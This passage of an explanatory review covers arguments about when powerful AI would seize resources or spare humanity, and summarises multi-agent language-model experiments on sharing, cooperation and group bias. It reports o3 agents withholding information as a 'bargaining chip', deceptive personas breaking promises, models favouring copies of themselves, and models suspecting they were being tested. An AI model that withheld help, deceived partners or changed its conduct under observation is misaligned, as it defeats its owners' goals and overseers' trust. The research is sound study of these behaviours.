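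Shulman suggests building AI systems that people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The table shows why the first is useful. An agent that is certain to win a conflict without losses will settle for half the resource if half satisfies it, but will accept nothing less than all of it if its wants are unlimited. If 1% were enough, people could avoid conflict by giving up only that much. The two sides might still fail to agree, for the same reasons that other bargains fail.

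### Fear of a stronger agent

Waser argues that an agent can never rule out that a more powerful one, possibly its own offspring, will appear and punish it for abusing its power. Suppose that if A takes everything, it has probability r of being punished this way and losing it all. For an agent with unlimited wants, trying for everything is then worth 0.8 × (1 − r), which is below 0.6 when r is above 25%. If A would otherwise be certain to win, the threshold is 40%. An agent that already has enough needs much less deterrence. If it is certain to beat B and its own share is safe, any chance of later punishment is a reason to leave B alone.

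The argument depends on the stronger agent treating restrained agents better than greedy ones. If it would take everything from A whether or not A attacks, its existence reduces the value of both choices by the same proportion, and A should still attack. The stronger agent might also prefer agents that had gathered as many resources as possible. Without evidence about what a stronger agent would want, A has little reason to expect restraint to please it. The same problem arises for Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists, since a different god might punish that belief.

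Nevertheless, the prospect of a stronger agent could justify help that takes little from the helper. Suppose A holds 60 units and could save B by giving up 1. This is worthwhile for a selfish A if it lowers A's chance of losing everything by about 1.7 percentage points. An extremely powerful agent could probably support humanity with an even smaller fraction of its resources. *Message to Any Future AI*, which Alexey Turchin wrote for future machines to read, discusses an improved version of Pascal's wager and the possibility that benevolence would help most AIs achieve their goals. Turchin estimates that publishing it raises humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1%.

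### Restraint and benevolence

An agent that leaves B's 40% share alone has not advanced any of B's goals. It would do the same if that share were empty land. If B were starving, leaving its share alone would not feed it, and a selfish agent with limited wants would have no reason to give it food.

Even so, limited wants make benevolence much easier. If half the resource fully satisfies A, then A can give B 10% of the resource out of its own 60% without losing any utility, provided it is sure not to need the surplus. If A is selfish, it is indifferent between giving and keeping the surplus, but if it puts any positive weight on B's payoff, it will give. An agent with unlimited wants loses utility with every unit it gives away, so it would need a weight above 1 to make the same transfer.

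Concern for B can also prevent a conflict when the losses from fighting alone wouldn't. Suppose A has unlimited wants and is sure of 60% of a resource if it doesn't attack. If it attacks, it has an 80% chance of winning, but the conflict destroys a fifth of the resource and the winner takes the rest. If A is selfish, it attacks, because it expects to get 64% that way. But attacking also cuts B's expected share from 40% to 16%, so A won't attack if it values B's share more than 1/6 as much as its own. If conflict destroyed nothing, A's expected gain would equal B's expected loss, so A would have to value B's share as much as its own.

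## What language-model agents do

The calculations so far take an agent's weight w as given. A language model has no setting for w. Its owner states a goal in a prompt, but training may already have given the model other tendencies, and the model may misjudge what the goal requires. Researchers can look for these problems by comparing what the model does with what would be rational given its stated goal. This is easiest when the helper loses nothing by helping, because then any concern for others is reason enough to help.

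### Free help under a shared goal

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) simulates a company of this kind, in which ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, but sending pieces neither earns nor costs it anything. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

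In the earlier notation, c = 0 and b is positive. Within a single exchange, a selfish agent is indifferent between sending and withholding, while an agent that follows the prompt should always send. The best plan is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Agents can request and receive pieces in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this plan averaged 204 tasks.

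A model can fall short of 204 because it won't share or because it plays badly. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sends all the requests and the model decides whether to answer them, so a low score suggests unwillingness to share. In the other, the system answers every request truthfully, so a low score suggests that the model is bad at asking for the right pieces or submitting its tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of perfect play, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the results when the researchers spelled out the best plan in the prompt and when they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared.

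| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Plan spelled out | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
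| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed. o3 had the opposite problem. It did almost perfectly when it could count on replies and very badly when it had to supply them, answering 62% of the automated requests. A task needs four pieces, so if each request succeeds 62% of the time, all four arrive at the first attempt only about 14% of the time.

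The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for language about withholding or leverage. They found it in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game was for sale. Holding back information until others pay for it can make sense for a selfish trader, but it only causes delay when an agent wants the group to earn as much as possible.

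The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over its requests, yet only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. It answered 76% of the requests but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, compared with 100% when replies were automated. Automating requests therefore does not completely isolate willingness, because agents can still fail to submit finished work. The many incoming requests may have distracted o3-mini.

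The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Even so, o3's behaviour fits neither the goal in the prompt nor simple selfishness. The improvement might suggest selfishness, because the bonus made sharing in a selfish agent's own interest, but a selfish agent would then have answered every request, and o3 answered only 69%. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gained more from having the plan spelled out than from the bonus, which suggests that they had partly failed to work out what the group goal required.

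Developers can also reward sharing during training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes three models trained with rewards for sharing, requesting and using information. After training, all three had higher average scores on seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on.

### Newer models working for their own scores

The eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested date from 2025. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them much newer, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each could observe only eight outputs per function. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own average score. It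 mentioned a shared message board but no other agents, and it did not ask for cooperation. In the main comparison all five agents had the same functions, so pooling their results could have given them up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol posted about 28. Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna posted none. These agents had no particular reason to think that anyone would read the board, so posting nothing was not a refusal to help.

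Only the three most talkative models gained much from the board. On a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.5, Argon improved from 0.63 without the board to 0.94 with it. Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1. In the runs that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely, Astra agents mostly compared results after using up nearly all their observations. Argon agents asked each other to wait for the first results and then divided up the remaining inputs. Selfish agents in a joint search often fail to divide the work like this. Coordination may have been easier because every agent in a group was a copy of the same model.

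These exchanges look instrumental, but the evidence does not settle the motive. Before first reading a peer's message, Sol agents with 16 observations per function posted about as often whether or not they shared any functions. Afterwards, they posted 32 more messages per run if they shared all eight functions, but only eight more if they shared none. A selfish agent would keep talking to peers with useful data, but an agent that cared about its peers would also post more when its own data was useful to them.

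Fable's posts are harder to explain by self-interest. Its agents typically found an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, when they had nothing left to gain. This could be benevolence or just a habit of reporting finished work. The summaries helped very little, since the other agents rarely read them.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward often helped each other without being told to. They also found that some of this help harmed third parties.

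### Contributions that benefit nobody

Some acts that look cooperative make no sense under any weight w. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game where such acts are possible, the collective-risk dilemma, which other researchers designed to study how groups respond to climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses what they have left with probability p.

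If all six contribute 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40 × (1 − p). So for players who care only about expected payoffs, reaching the target is better when p is above 1/2 and worse when it is below. At p = 0 there is no loss to prevent, so contributing makes the contributor poorer without helping anyone, and neither a selfish nor an impartial agent should do it.

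Huynh and colleagues had copies of five models play together, with ten games per condition. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but did not say what each player should want. A second version removed the moral language. A third also said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The average contributions per player were:

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
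|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best equal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models paid to prevent a loss that could not happen. Removing the moral language hardly changed this, but stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated the contributions from Claude and Gemini. Both models could therefore see that there was no risk, and their earlier contributions had some other cause. The same two models still paid in full at a risk of 10%, although keeping everything would have given them an average of 36 instead of 20. An extremely cautious player might do this too, because a player who keeps everything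 and is unlucky ends up with nothing.

Huynh and colleagues paired one model with five scripted players that never contributed. One player can supply at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so the group could not reach the target, though the model could only find this out by playing. Qwen still contributed another 12 units on average after the record of past rounds showed that the group could no longer succeed, which caution cannot explain.

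Models did not always follow the plan they identified as better. Under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer when the researchers asked them separately which plan had the higher payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

The models may have defaulted to an equal split, the most obvious fair rule. Removing two hints about equal shares from the prompt did not make any model contribute less, although a model could still calculate an equal share from the target. If this is imitation, the models seem to imitate what people consider fair more than what people do. In the original experiment with human players, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

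### Imitating the group

Agents can also pick up norms from each other. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies of eight agents, divided into two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made a series of one-off decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other.

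Earlier experiments had found strong favouritism from a group label alone, but in those experiments the agent could not keep any points, so it gave up nothing by favouring one side. When Chen let agents keep points, the median effect of the label fell from about 6 to about 2 among the 12 OpenAI models that had shown a large effect. The agents' past experience then mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, having played the ten rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which extended even to strangers with the same label.

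This could have been loyalty to the group or imitation of its behaviour. Chen separated the two by replacing the agents' real history with invented ones, in which each group favoured itself, everyone split the points evenly, or the agent's own group favoured the other. The agents could keep points in these tests too:

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
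|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Every model favoured the other group if its own group had done so, whereas a loyal agent would favour its own group after any of these histories. Opus, unusually, copied generosity toward outsiders much more readily than favouritism toward its own group. Individual reputation could also outweigh the group's example, since the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group.

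GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions in real play, but it imitated favouritism when shown a history of it. Every copy began by splitting evenly, so in real play each saw only even splits. An owner who tested Astra only among copies of itself could mistake this for a firm commitment to impartiality, and would not learn how it behaves among agents with different habits.

Wording also had a large effect, especially on smaller models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the extra favouritism that GPT-4.1 mini showed because of past experience fell from 3.8 points to about zero. In nine stronger models, this extra favouritism persisted across all four versions of the prompt.

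### Benevolent values and benevolent personas

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how benevolence written into agents' prompts affects a community. They placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town with three factories. Agents shared the output of the factory where they worked, needed resources every day to survive, and could send messages, give resources away or attack each other. The prompts either emphasised or suppressed one of ten basic human values from a widely used psychological theory.

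Communities in which every agent's prompt suppressed benevolence quickly collapsed. Suppressing it in about a quarter of the agents was enough to cause an abrupt drop in population. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that a community could lose about 19 members under the ordinary prompt before it tended to die out, compared with five without benevolence. Emphasising power also reduced cooperation, with an abrupt change when about three quarters of the agents had that value.

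Emphasising benevolence slightly reduced output per agent, from 1.3 to 1.2, and made agents flatter each other more. Survival in the town depended on cooperation, so benevolence may matter less where resources are plentiful. Because the study compared whole communities, its results don't show whether a single agent would have gained by being less benevolent than its neighbours.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, provide that kind of comparison. They gave copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, one of three hidden personas. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, benevolent agents avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents misled others for their own benefit. Pairs then played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when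 only one player defected. One action in ten went wrong at random. When agents could exchange messages, their average payoffs per round were:

| Agent | Neutral partner | Benevolent partner | Deceptive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.84 | 1.55 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

The benevolent persona did at least as well as the others against every type of partner, so even an owner who cared only about payoffs could choose it. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. Honest agents could explain that a defection had been an accident and resume cooperation. However, the benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. Their persona prohibited deceiving or exploiting others, which is less demanding than requiring agents to help them. The benevolent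 agents' success is therefore better evidence for honesty than for generosity.

Deception was advantageous in a game where agents could not withhold help from a cheat. Four agents played a game like Clean Up, choosing each round whether to clean or to harvest apples. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.1 apples per round, compared with 1.4 for each of the others. When agents could not send messages, the gap narrowed to 3.8 versus 2.1. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds when they harvested. The benevolent agents kept cleaning because the apples would otherwise have run out for everyone.

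### Inferring goals from behaviour

A single experiment rarely shows whether an agent's help is terminal or instrumental. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes changing one motive at a time. For example, a researcher can tell an agent that its future partners will see its choices. This gives a selfish agent a new reason to help but does not change how much the recipient gains. If the agent becomes more helpful, at least some of its help is instrumental.

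Perrault and Wilder ran a simulation in which models earn credits to pay for their own running costs, and the simulation shuts down any model whose balance falls below zero. The models chose between options that affected their own credits and another model's. From these choices, they calculated how much a model valued another's credits compared with its own, which is close to a direct estimate of w.

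Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly all partners' interests the same weight as its own and would usually accept its own shutdown to keep the other model running. Making its choices public changed little, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of its help was not instrumental. This evidence is limited because on several choices Fable was already helping almost every time and had little room to help more. GPT-5.6 Sol gave equal weight to a model with similar goals but less to most others. It became more generous when its choices were public, so its help to less similar models was at least partly instrumental.

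These weights changed with the prompt. Sol would often accept its own shutdown so that another model could gain 10,000 credits if the prompt called that model its "continuation", but almost never if an otherwise identical description called it a "fork". When the prompt said that this was a test, repeated many times and scored by average credits, Sol became much more selfish, and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models, which could raise the average if the copies did the same.

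Reading a model's reasoning does not settle the question either. Several changes in Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. GLM-5.3, whose full reasoning was available, treated a partner differently if it had wasted credits on video games, but did not clearly give that as the reason. GLM also mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its ordinary responses, and Fable did so in 4%. Either model might have suspected this more often than it said.

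Mistakes also make an agent's goals harder to infer, because an agent that miscalculates can look selfish or generous by accident. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its departures from the best choice, then checks whether the same preferences appear in three dilemmas. A preference that holds across several dilemmas is better evidence of a goal than one inferred from a single dilemma, but it may still hold only for a particular role. Fable was spending its own credits in the simulation, so its generosity there does not show that it would be equally generous with an owner's money.
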